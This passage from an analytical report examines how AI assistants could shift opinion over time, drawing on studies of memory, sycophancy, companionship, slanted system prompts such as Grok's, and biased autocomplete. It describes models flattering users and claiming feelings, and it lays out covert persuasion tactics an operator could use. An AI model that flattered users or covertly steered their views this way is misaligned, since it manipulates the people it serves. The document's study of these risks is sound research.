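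That estimate counts against the expectation that richer data makes a large difference, because the AI had people's reasons in their own words. But the AI without a profile could learn much the same thing after a message or two. The 0.43 points therefore measure the benefit of knowing those reasons from the start, which is less than the whole benefit of understanding someone. This head start hardly changes a community's total shift. In the earlier worked example, raising the average change from 5 points to 5.43 would raise the shift from 1.8 points to just under 2.

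### What memory does to an AI's answers

Research on memory has mostly examined the AI's behaviour, and much of it concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Developers train models partly on which answers people rate highly, and a memory gives the model evidence of what a particular person would rate highly.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested models with real chat histories. Over two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot their everyday questions, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then had five models give personal advice with and without these histories, and another model judged whether each answer acknowledged any wrongdoing by the user. A memory profile, which is a summary of the history, made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more likely to side with the user. The increase was 33%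 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini.

Knowledge of the user only partly explained why models became more agreeable. After reading invented conversations that had nothing to do with the user, Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9%. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, did not become significantly more or less agreeable with either the full history or the profile. Developers may therefore be able to give a model memory without making it more agreeable.

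Jain and colleagues also asked two of the models to explain political subjects, and participants rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views. The explanations leaned further towards the participant's views only when the model had correctly inferred the participant's politics, and then by between a quarter and half a point on a four-point scale. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred participants' politics at least roughly correctly in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45%.

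Tests with artificial cases support the link between memory and agreement. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how AI models use long-term memories, ran 200 cases on five models with and without the memories. Removing the memories greatly reduced sycophancy, though the models still failed about 30% of the time. The model that graded the answers was given the memories in both conditions, so it may have counted some accidental agreement as sycophancy. If so, the true effect of memory was larger than measured. *Recalling Too Well* tested three popular memory systems and also concluded that they may increase sycophancy.

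### When the user persuades the AI

Users can also influence the model during a conversation. In Jiang, Guo and colleagues' *Beyond One-Way Influence*, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to oppose whatever view the participant held on one of 50 controversial topics. After the two had argued for at least ten minutes, the researchers asked both for a rating on a nine-point scale, which they converted to a five-point scale for the analysis. The ratings of people who talked with the ordinary chatbot moved by 0.87 points on average, hardly more than the 0.75 in a control group that read an opposing statement and could search the web. The chatbot's rating moved by 1.19 points, mostly towards the participant's view.

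When the chatbot had a profile of the participant, its position moved further, by 1.48 points. Participants moved by 0.93 points, still not significantly more than the control group. Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalisation amplifies movement on both sides, but each group had only about 80 people, and chance could produce differences of this size. They also counted movement in either direction, so their measure does not distinguish participants who moved towards the AI's position from those who moved away from it. The experiment is therefore a weak test of persuasion. It is better evidence that a chatbot can drift from its assigned position, which an operator would have to prevent over years of contact.

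### Agreement and later persuasion

An AI that agrees with everyone doesn't help an operator who wants to move opinion in one direction. Suppose one user rates support for a nuclear plant at 70 and another at 30, and an assistant encourages both. They might end at 75 and 25, which leaves the average at 50. In the formula for a community's total shift, the conversations cancel out and *a* is close to zero. Both ratings might also stay the same while the users become surer of their views, collect more arguments for their side and lose interest in the other. An agreement scale wouldn't measure these changes. An operator who already likes what most people think would be content with this effect, since people who are surer of their views are harder for anyone else to persuade.

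By agreeing with a user, an assistant might earn trust that its operator can later use to change the user's mind on another question. Jain and colleagues cite research in which a less friendly chatbot earned more trust by agreeing with users. A user who has found the assistant supportive about a quarrel at work may listen to it about the plant.

Selective agreement could also change a user's opinion. Many people have reasons on both sides of a question and mention whichever comes to mind. An assistant could respond warmly each time a user voices a doubt about the plant and pass quickly over anything the user says in its favour. It would never contradict the user, but after a hundred conversations it would have dwelt on the user's doubts and neglected their reasons in favour. A memory would make this easier, because the assistant could bring back a doubt that the user had forgotten. The sycophancy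 experiments don't show whether this would work, because they measured the models' answers and did not follow users to see whether their opinions changed.

### Who is more easily moved

Personal information could help an operator choose whom to talk to, even if it adds little to what the AI says. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) looked for traits that predict persuasion among 770 Italian adults who had repeated conversations with an AI in the Talk2AI project. People reported more change of opinion if they trusted language models, were agreeable and extraverted, or had a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking. A statistical model using personal traits and features of the conversations accounted for about a third of the variation in reported change.

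The result for need for cognition fits the evidence that these systems persuade by supplying large amounts of information, which appeals most to people who like to think about it, though one might expect thoughtful people to resist.

The paper's title claims more than its data can support. Carrillo and colleagues asked people how much a conversation had changed their views, and agreeable people may be more likely to answer "a lot". When participants rated the strength of their original arguments, most gave ratings close to their initial ones. Every participant talked with an AI, so there was no comparison group that didn't, and the traits may partly predict how people fill in questionnaires. Trust is the most useful of these predictors for the larger argument because it can change over time, while extraversion mostly doesn't.

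### Years of personal history

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an AI can use years of someone's real conversations to change that person's opinion. A company with a popular assistant could run such an experiment privately.

The closest test of memory is *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study in which 992 people talked with an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the AI remembered the earlier sessions, another had a summary of a long survey about the person, and a third had neither. People in all three groups became more willing to take the AI's advice as the days passed. Willingness rose no faster in the memory group than in the group with neither. It rose faster in the survey group, but that group started lower.

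After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less willing to take advice than those in the non-personalised group. The memory version had no stored information yet, so its instructions to personalise may have caused the difference. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI that acts familiar too soon can seem presumptuous.

Two further results suggest that memory may give an AI an advantage, although both come from exploratory analyses that the researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran. In a final task about unusual uses for a household object, people who had talked with the remembering AI accepted more of its plausible suggestions, but no more of its impossible ones. They also came to disclose personal information at a faster rate from day to day. If that continued, people would tell the AI more because it remembered what they had already said, which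 would give it more to remember. The study measured advice-taking and disclosure, so it doesn't show whether memory helps an AI change people's political or moral views.

Years of conversation would contain information that surveys don't collect, and might show which arguments had changed the user's mind before, whose opinion the user respects, and what the user worries about at night. A system could use this to choose both the wording and the timing of an argument. But most of the record would be routine material such as recipes and work emails, and some of it would be out of date. If the model drew the wrong conclusion from the record, its message could lose as much persuasiveness as one tailored to the wrong person.

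To test what knowing the person adds, researchers could ask long-term users for permission to use their conversation histories, then randomly assign each user to an AI with their full history, a one-page profile of them, or neither. All three AIs would argue for the same position for the same length of time. The one-page profile would be essential because without it, researchers couldn't tell whether a benefit came from years of conversation or from a few basic facts.

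## What a relationship of months or years adds

Even an AI that remembered little about its user might become more persuasive over a long relationship. The user might come to trust it and check fewer of its claims, or grow attached to it and find it unpleasant to disagree. Regular conversations might renew a persuasive effect that would otherwise fade. An AI that talks with someone every day also has many chances to raise a question at a good moment, and some control over which questions come up.

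These channels can work separately. A person can trust an accountant without feeling attached to them, or love a relative and still ignore their politics. The evidence for the channels is uneven. Researchers have measured growing trust in AI and attachment to it in trials of up to four weeks, but most of the evidence on the choice of moment and subject comes from human persuaders and the news media.

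### How common companions are

The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports a May 2026 Elon University survey in which 27% of American adults who use the internet counted as "AI companion users". This broad category includes anyone who had used a chatbot in the previous six months for at least one of seven personal purposes, including amusement. Of these users, 66% mentioned amusement, but only 20% had turned to AI when they felt lonely and 9% for romantic chat. The last two groups make up about 5% and 2% of adult internet users.

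Among the companion users, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, which is about one in twelve of all adult internet users. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% would miss it a lot and 36% would not miss it at all. Most (59%) would rather talk to friends and family, while 11% would rather talk to AI.

Few of these relationships involve a product sold as a companion. In the same survey, 83% of the group had used ChatGPT and 8% Character.AI, a service built around invented characters. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that a third of its 2,028 British participants had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The same system may therefore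 help someone with both a tax return and a quarrel with their sister.

Only 11% of the American companion users had used AI to explore who or what to vote for, while 26% had used it to explore their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs. But 46% had complete trust or a lot of trust in its information and advice, and 39% had told it things they would not tell other people.

### Trust that lowers scrutiny

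Nobody can check everything they hear, so people check less when a source has a good record. Someone who has asked an assistant 500 questions about recipes, tax forms and train times, and found the answers sound, will reasonably expect the next answer to be sound too. This inference works for questions of the same kind, but less well for a question about the safety of a nuclear plant, where the user can't easily find out whether the answer was right. An operator could exploit this by keeping an assistant accurate on nearly everything and slanting its answers on one subject.

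Experiments with AI show that trust grows with use, at least at first. In the five-day Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues found that people felt closer to the AI and rated it more competent and useful from one session to the next. The daily increases were small, about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, and were similar whether or not the AI remembered earlier sessions. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than an acquaintance, a friend or an expert on the subject. Repeated contact alone seems to have produced these changes, but everyone in the study talked with an AI, so some of the rise could come from getting used to the task or the rating scales.

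Early trust in an assistant may also lead to more trust later. Carrillo and colleagues cite research in which people's earlier trust in AI advice affected their later trust, and the same was true of their reliance on it. A good first month with an assistant could therefore matter more than a good tenth month.

Research on AI offers little evidence on whether this trust makes people less careful. In the Talk2AI project, people who trusted language models reported more change of opinion, but their trust predated the study. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with poor reasons. So users still exercise some judgement, though the experiment is weak evidence about users who have relied on the same system for years.

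In romance-baiting scams, criminals exchange affectionate messages with a target for weeks before they mention a fake investment. They would hardly spend those weeks if strangers complied as readily as friends. This shows that the wait is profitable for the criminals, but not that it makes each target easier to persuade. Many targets drop out along the way, and those who remain may have been the easiest to persuade from the start. An AI assistant that must influence ordinary users can't discard the sceptical ones in the same way.

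### Attachment that makes disagreement costly

People often don't voice small disagreements with close friends because they want to avoid a quarrel, and a view they have repeatedly left unchallenged may start to feel like their own. An AI could have this kind of influence only if its users became attached to it and then felt uncomfortable disagreeing with it.

In the most thorough test of whether attachment develops, Kirk and colleagues had British adults talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They controlled the AI's manner with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. The five settings ranged from cold and formal to very warm. At the warm end, the AI's replies included jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, details about "itself" and expressions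 of interest in the relationship. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional life or British policy, using an AI with or without a memory of earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions a month later.

On scales from 0 to 100, people who talked with the warm versions were 6 points sadder at the end of each week's conversations than those who talked with the cold versions. They also felt 10 points better understood, relied on the AI 3 points more, and were 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Moderate warmth had the strongest effects, while the warmest setting put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was about a quarter of the way from neutral to the warmest setting, fairly close to the most effective level.

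The sadness grew by about 2 points a week, and faster with the warm versions, even though people felt less understood over time. Most of the rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose access. After the last session, participants could leave or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% said goodbye. Their odds of doing so were twice those of the single-session group, although the researchers had not assigned people to the two groups at random. Nearly a quarter of participants missed the AI more as they enjoyed it less, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues compare to mild dependence. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern.

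A month of brief chats with Llama 3.1, a fairly old model, was thus enough to produce a small but measurable attachment in a general population. A 6-point difference in sadness is much milder than a fear of disagreeing with the AI, although a minority feel far more strongly and some users have campaigned to keep a model that its developer planned to withdraw. The trial also included weekly tasks in which the AI discussed moral dilemmas or encouraged people to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. Those tasks could show whether attached users are easier to persuade, but Kirk and colleagues reserved the results for a separate paper.

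Attachment to an AI may work differently from attachment to a friend, who can take offence and leave. A chatbot stays, and many people like it because it doesn't judge them. Warm models also tend to give way to users. When Kirk and colleagues moved the steering vector from its coldest to its warmest tested setting, the model's score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% to 89%. Users who grow fond of such a model have rarely had to disagree with it. An operator who wanted to use that fondness to persuade them would need a model that is warm in general but firm on the chosen subject, and the firmness might make the model seem less warm.

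Attachment might have a greater effect by reducing people's contact with others. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) takes its title from the main finding of a trial in which 1,400 Americans had 12 conversations over three weeks with a flattering, challenging or neutral AI, or had none. Akbulut and colleagues likewise found that people became less comfortable asking other people for advice after five days with an AI, except in the group whose AI used a survey profile. Friends and relatives are the people most likely to tell a user that the chatbot is wrong. If the user consults them less, a slanted view is more likely to last, whatever its source.

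### Choosing the moment

Because persuasive effects fade, a conversation has more influence on a decision if it takes place shortly beforehand. Suppose that a conversation moves someone's view of a nuclear plant by 10 points and that 40% of this shift survives a month. If the conversation takes place on the eve of a referendum, the full 10 points remain when the person votes. If it takes place a month earlier, only 4 remain. A canvasser has to guess when each voter will decide and find them at home. An assistant that people open every morning can talk to them shortly before they decide, whenever that is, and may even learn from them when they plan to fill in a postal ballot.

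That advantage follows from evidence that effects fade. There is less evidence that it helps to wait until the user is tired, frightened or lonely. Fraudsters often seek out people who have recently lost a partner, which suggests that they find grief useful, but they may only be looking for people with money and free time. AI certainly has the opportunity to reach people in these moods. In the Elon University survey, 51% of companion users agreed that talking to AI helped them feel better when they were stressed or upset. Kirk and colleagues measured people's mood before every emotional conversation, but they report how the AI changed mood, not whether mood made people easier to influence.

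Timing also includes how long a system waits. In Kokotajlo's invented case, a system raises a topic, drops it, and returns a week later with its real argument. This tactic depends on the wait making the user more receptive. The user might get used to the idea in that time, but might also think of objections or forget that the topic came up before.

### Choosing the subject

An assistant can influence a judgement without changing any of the beliefs behind it, by making some of them come to mind more often. Suppose the woman in the opening example rates her local party at 80 for its housing policy and 30 for its energy policy. If both count equally, her overall rating is 55. If her assistant's morning news summaries cover energy so often that it comes to make up 70% of her judgement, her rating falls to 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 30 = 45, even though she has read no argument against the party.

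Research on the news media supports both steps. Audiences tend to call issues important when those issues get heavy coverage, and they then give them more weight when judging politicians. An AI's selection would be harder for others to notice than a newspaper's, because nobody else sees the same summary. But an assistant has less control than an editor, because users choose most of the subjects they discuss with it.

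The main trials of long contact could not test this channel because they fixed the choice of subject in advance. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial picked from a menu of 25 topics. Akbulut and colleagues set a topic for each day. In the Talk2AI project, each person kept one subject for all four weeks, and the models had hidden instructions never to let the user change it. Researchers could instead vary which true stories an assistant includes in a daily briefing, and then ask people which issues matter to them. This experiment would need no false claims or persuasive text.

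### The arithmetic of repetition

Repetition can offset forgetting, and a simple model shows by how much. Let each conversation move a person's view by *e* points, and let a share *r* of the accumulated shift survive until the next conversation. The shift is *e* after the first conversation. By the time of the second it has shrunk to *re*, and the second conversation raises it to *e* + *re*. After *n* conversations it is

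*e*(1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹) = *e*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*)

As the conversations continue, *r*ⁿ shrinks towards zero. The shift just after a conversation therefore approaches *e*/(1 − *r*), and the shift just before the next one approaches *re*/(1 − *r*). The second figure matters more for an opinion that people might act on at any time, because it is the lowest point the shift reaches once the pattern has settled.

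The value of *r* depends on how far apart the conversations are. The first two rows below set *e* at 10 points and use the retention figures for single conversations, about 40% after a month and 14% after five to ten months. The third row spreads the monthly loss evenly over the weeks.

| Time between conversations | *r* | Shift just after a conversation | Shift just before the next |
|---|---|---|---|
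| About ten months | 0.14 | 11.6 | 1.6 |
| One month | 0.40 | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| One week | 0.81 | 53 | 43 |

Repetition adds almost nothing at the longest interval, because the effect of each conversation has nearly faded before the next. It adds more when conversations are monthly, but the shift is already 15.6 points after three of them, and continuing for years would add only about another point. Weekly conversations would move someone by half the scale. The same calculation for daily conversations gives a shift of more than 300 points on a 100-point scale, so the model plainly fails at short intervals.

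These large numbers depend on three assumptions. One is that every conversation has the same effect. If each were just 10% weaker than the one before, the shift from monthly conversations would peak at about 13 points in the third month and fall to less than 6 by the twelfth. The effect could weaken because users get bored, and a user who has already heard an AI's facts on a question learns little from hearing them again.

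The model also leaves out any increase in disagreement from other people. Ordinary disagreement is already part of *r*, but friends who notice someone's views changing may push back harder. If this extra pushback took off 4 points between one monthly conversation and the next, the shift would settle at 10 points just after each conversation and zero just before the next, so the AI would have no lasting effect.

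A constant *r* can also make the estimate too low. If most of an effect disappears within weeks but the rest fades slowly, the remainders from many conversations add up. Suppose that every effect falls to 40% of its initial size after one month and to 14% after ten, along a smooth curve that keeps flattening. Just after the last of twelve monthly conversations, the total shift would be about 33 points, twice what the constant rate gives. The example is only illustrative, but it shows that a slow remainder that looks unimportant after one conversation could determine the size of the total shift after fifty.

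### Whether the effects add up

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 770 Italians talked with an AI model once a week for four weeks. Each person discussed a single subject, either climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation, with one of four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or a Mistral model. Each conversation had ten exchanges. After each one, participants rated the strength of their original arguments, how far the conversation had changed their views, and how human the AI seemed. They also said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep instead of giving it to a relevant charity.

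Little influence seems to have accumulated across conversations. Carrillo and colleagues sorted the ratings into five bands and found that people mostly stayed in the same band or moved to the next one. Those who were very sure of their original arguments after the first conversation seldom became much less sure. The researchers interpret people's reports of changed opinions as a sign that people felt influenced, rather than as a measure of lasting change.

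This is evidence against the fastest version of the repetition model. With *e* at 10 and weekly retention of 0.81, the shift would grow from 10 points after the first conversation to 30 after the fourth, and many people would have crossed into another band. A slower build-up could have gone undetected, because two of the bands are about 30 points wide and a drift of 2 or 3 points a week would leave most people in the same band. Nobody rated their arguments before the first conversation, so the results can't show any change that conversation caused.

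The models also had no position to argue for. They had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the user's reasoning and keep answers to about 100 words, and the website encouraged users to challenge them. A persuader with a fixed aim and room for long, factual messages might be more persuasive. Finally, only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four weeks, and those who stayed may have been unusually fond of debate or comfortable with hearing objections.

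*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) points towards more accumulation. In this small experiment, people rated how immoral an action was from 1 to 9, then discussed it for about five minutes with a chatbot instructed to push low ratings up and high ratings down without revealing the direction. The changes had not faded two weeks later. If nothing faded, *r* would be 1 and each conversation would add its full effect until the person reached the end of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle by themselves, so the result depends heavily on the comparison with conversations that did not try to persuade. People may also have firmer opinions about a referendum than about an invented misdeed.

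Kirk and colleagues report a third result, about a general belief that nobody asked their AI to promote. When asked after a month of conversations whether AI systems are really conscious and have feelings, people who had talked with the warm versions gave ratings 5 points higher than the others did. In the single-session group, the difference a month later was less than 1 point and could easily be chance. The AI had in effect supplied evidence every day by claiming feelings and experiences. The single-session group had also had a month to forget, so the comparison can't show whether the effect built up over many conversations or appeared because the last one was recent. Either way, an operator in regular contact would get an effect that an operator with one conversation would not.

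### Boredom, departure and discovery

Familiarity can weaken a persuader's appeal. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people at first rated the warm versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. People tired slightly of the warm versions and slowly came to like the cold ones. Helpfulness ratings did not differ between warm and cold versions and held steady over the month. An operator's charm is therefore likely to fade more than its usefulness, which may make a plain, competent assistant a better long-term channel for influence than a devoted companion.

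Users can also leave a system or use more than one. Nearly half of the companion users in the Elon University survey regularly used at least two chatbots. If those chatbots had different slants, or one had none, the user would keep hearing the other side. The first operator would also lose the trust it had built up whenever a user switched systems.

A new system may rebuild that trust quickly. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 Americans who used Replika or Character.AI, then had 110 of them talk once a week for four weeks with a plain chatbot built on GPT-4.1. The chatbot had a short instruction to listen and respond as a companion, and it could draw on earlier sessions. At first, people saw it differently from their own companion, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. People's feelings about their own companion also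 predicted how they saw the new one, so part of the relationship seems to consist of habits and expectations that users carry with them.

If that is right, leaving a companion protects a user from its operator but not from the operator of the next companion. The evidence for this is limited. All of the participants already used companions, so the results may not apply to people who have never had one. Only 84 participants remained by the fourth week, and if those who disliked the plain chatbot had dropped out, the average view of it would have improved without anyone changing their mind. Hwang and colleagues measured attachment, engagement and willingness to confide, but did not test persuasion.

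Discovery is the greater danger for an operator. People who learn that a friend has been paid to recommend things to them tend to reconsider the friendship as well as the recommendations. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaigner or a campaign chatbot had contacted them about a political issue. In some versions, the campaigner or chatbot tailored its arguments to their concerns to change their mind. People held both the attempt to persuade and the use of AI against the campaign. The contact was imaginary and came from strangers who were open about their purpose. A companion caught pushing an agenda after six years might lose far more trust, or its user might defend it, as people sometimes defend friends who have let them down.

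Exposure could also turn a companion's influence negative (*e* < 0 in the repetition model) if users started to treat its recommendations as a reason to believe the opposite. They might look back on years of its advice with the same suspicion. This risk gives an operator a reason to keep the slant small. A small slant is hard for a user to detect from one set of conversations, especially if the assistant is otherwise accurate. But it also moves the user less each time, so it has a meaningful effect only if the relationship is long and the influence of each conversation fades slowly.

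## How one operator can steer many conversations

A slant too small for any one user to notice can still matter when it reaches millions of people. Suppose an assistant has 50 million users whose views on a nuclear plant are spread evenly along a 100-point scale, and it moves each user's view up by one point in a way that lasts. About 500,000 people would cross from just below the midpoint to just above it, which could decide a close referendum.

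This works only if the conversations push in the same direction, which *a* measures in the formula for a community's total shift. An operator who controls an assistant that very many people already use could achieve this without fake accounts. An operator without such an assistant could run an AI swarm, a group of AI personas that pass for separate people.

### How an assistant acquires a slant

A language model learns from its training text which words tend to follow which, so it reproduces common views more readily than rare ones. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) cites small audits in which GPT-3's values were closer to those dominant in the United States than to those of other cultures. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers. If the raters, or the guidelines they follow, favour one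 side of a question, every copy of the model inherits that preference.

Owners can also add a slant after training. Most assistants' conversations begin with a system prompt, standing instructions that users normally don't see. Changing one sentence in it can alter the answers every user gets within minutes, at almost no cost. Many assistants also search the web, and whoever chooses their trusted sites can slant their answers while keeping each sentence accurate.

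Some models are slanted without any operator intending it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) cite several studies in which models' answers on American politics tended to lean left, which could have happened without anyone planning it. Jakesch and colleagues point out that a model's opinions may be accidental and may vary by user, product and context. The more they vary by user, the less users are exposed to the same slant.

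A sycophantic assistant tends to adopt each user's view, which makes it harder to give all users the same slant. When Jakesch and colleagues built a writing assistant to favour one side, its suggestions switched sides whenever a writer argued strongly for the other. To keep it on the chosen side, they had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. An operator trying to slant a popular assistant would face the same problem.

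### An owner who changed a chatbot's answers

Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is the best-known example of a chatbot whose political answers changed while the public was using it. Users of the social network X can bring it into public discussions. In May 2025 it began answering questions on unrelated subjects, including baseball, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said on X that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change violated its policies, and it began publishing Grok's system prompts.

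In early July 2025, xAI added an instruction to Grok's published prompt not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Days later, Grok praised Hitler in public replies, and xAI removed the line. In its apology, the company blamed a separate update that had been live for about 16 hours and had led Grok to echo users' posts, including extremist ones.

Musk's own part is clearest in an exchange that the *New York Times* described later that year in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*. Grok had named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok named low birth rates instead. The newspaper also asked Grok a set of political questions under successive versions of its prompt and found that the July changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right.

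These events show that an owner can change what a widely used chatbot tells people about politics overnight. Nobody seems to have measured whether this changed any user's opinion. The cruder changes were easy to spot because Grok's replies on X are public and thousands of people could compare them. A slight lean in private conversations would be harder to spot because people would have much less to compare. Publishing the system prompt helps people find only the slants that come from the prompt, not those that come from training.

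### Political decisions made with a slanted model

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested how a chatbot's political bias affects people who are only asking it for help. They gave 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. The versions differed only in their hidden instructions. Participants knew they would use an AI but not that it might be biased, and they sent it about five messages on average.

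In one task, they acted as a city mayor who had to divide money between four services. They drafted a budget, showed it to the model, discussed it and then submitted a final version. People who consulted a model from the other side of politics changed their drafts as follows, in percentage points of the budget:

| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
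|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

All but the last of these changes are too large to attribute to chance. Nearly half of the participants invited the influence by asking the model for its opinion, as a real mayor might ask an adviser.

The other task covered subjects that few people know well, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is legally harder to end. Most people used the model like a search engine, and 81% of first messages asked what the subject was. Even so, Democrats who used the conservative model became more favourable to the conservative proposals than Democrats who used the neutral one, and Republicans who used the liberal model became less favourable to them.

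On proposals that liberals usually support, the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one. The neutral model also moved members of both parties in the liberal direction, which perhaps left little room for more. This makes a slant hard to measure, because a model that takes no side can still move opinion by explaining a subject.

The slanted models persuaded users through the considerations they raised. When Fisher and colleagues classified the budget conversations, they found large differences in these considerations between the versions, but no clear difference in rhetorical technique. The conservative model emphasized citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal model emphasized equality and vulnerable residents. An answer could be slanted in this way without containing any false statements.

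The experiment used an old model with a strong slant and measured opinions only immediately afterwards. It is valuable because participants asked for information or advice, which is how people mostly use assistants, whereas in the experiments with champion debaters and canvassers, the AI openly argued a case.

### Writing assistants that shift their users' views

An AI can influence people without conversing with them. Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant, built on GPT-3, that favoured one side and suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that people with the assistant were twice as likely as those without it to write a paragraph agreeing with its view. They were also more likely to express that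 view in a survey afterwards.

Jakesch and colleagues called this "latent persuasion". The software makes one view easier to express than another, and people who express a view may come to hold it, without anyone composing a message for an audience.

The design left open whether the writing itself affected people's opinions or whether they had just read new arguments. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others addressed this in two further experiments with 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, people wrote about standardised tests in schools. AI suggestions in favour of the tests moved their opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with people who wrote alone. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less.

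Half a point on a five-point scale corresponds to about 12 points out of 100. That is close to the immediate effect of arguing with a leading model for 15 minutes, although the questions and scales differ too much for an exact comparison. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions. They may have been influenced by reading the suggestions, or by having to decide each time why they disagreed.

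In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks in advance and covered four subjects, including the death penalty and fracking. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not. Most users of the slanted assistants called them reasonable and balanced. The researchers measured opinions only soon after the writing task, so the effect may be short-lived.

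Biased autocomplete matters little when one person uses it, but Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* notes that large numbers of people using the same biased model could sway a whole population's position. AI-assisted text also reaches other readers. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 2,939 people wrote political paragraphs with and without help from leading models, and 11,091 others judged the paragraphs without knowing which had been written with AI help. The paper concludes that this help distorts how readers see the writers and their opinions. A writer who resists the software's influence might therefore still pass some of it on to readers.

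Frequent brief interactions with one biased AI can also make people's own judgements more biased. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged 300 times whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and saw an AI's answer each time. They changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed, and their own judgements became more biased. However, people may give up a perceptual judgement like this more easily than a political one, because it doesn't involve party loyalty.

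### Whether it helps to know about the slant

A shared slant would be a much weaker tool if people could discount it once they knew about it. The evidence on whether they can is mixed. In the budget and opinion tasks, 54% of people with a slanted model recognised its bias, but Fisher and colleagues could not detect that it influenced them any less. However, the groups were small, and the researchers asked about bias only after the conversations, when people the model had already persuaded may have been less likely to call it biased.

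Williams-Ceci's team tested whether warnings would reduce the shift by randomly choosing some writers to be warned before or after they wrote. Neither warning reduced it. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told the university's press office that "nothing helped", according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

A more pointed warning did partly work. DiGiuseppe and Robison had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT was instructed to argue truthfully for the view that most economists take. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning also showed the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, beside a politician from that party.

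Belief in the misconception fell by 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no warning, and by 0.86 among those who saw the strongest one. DiGiuseppe and Robison describe this as a 28% loss of persuasion, with an interval from 16% to 40%. The true loss may be somewhat larger, because everyone in the study started with the misconception and some would have given a milder answer the second time anyway. If that accounted for 0.2 of each fall, the warning would have cut real persuasion from 1.0 to 0.66, or by 34%.

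Transcripts suggest why this warning worked when the warning to writers failed. People who believed the AI was against their party wrote and argued more. A general warning of political bias, with no party named, had much less effect. Someone using autocomplete has no opponent to argue with, and the suggestions arrive while the writer is thinking about something else. This explanation fits both results, but no experiment has compared the two settings directly.

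Even the strongest warning left about two thirds of the effect in place. It also made an AI that was correcting mistakes less persuasive. A rival can therefore use an accusation of bias against an honest assistant as easily as against a slanted one, and an operator's best protection is a reputation for neutrality.

### What a swarm could do

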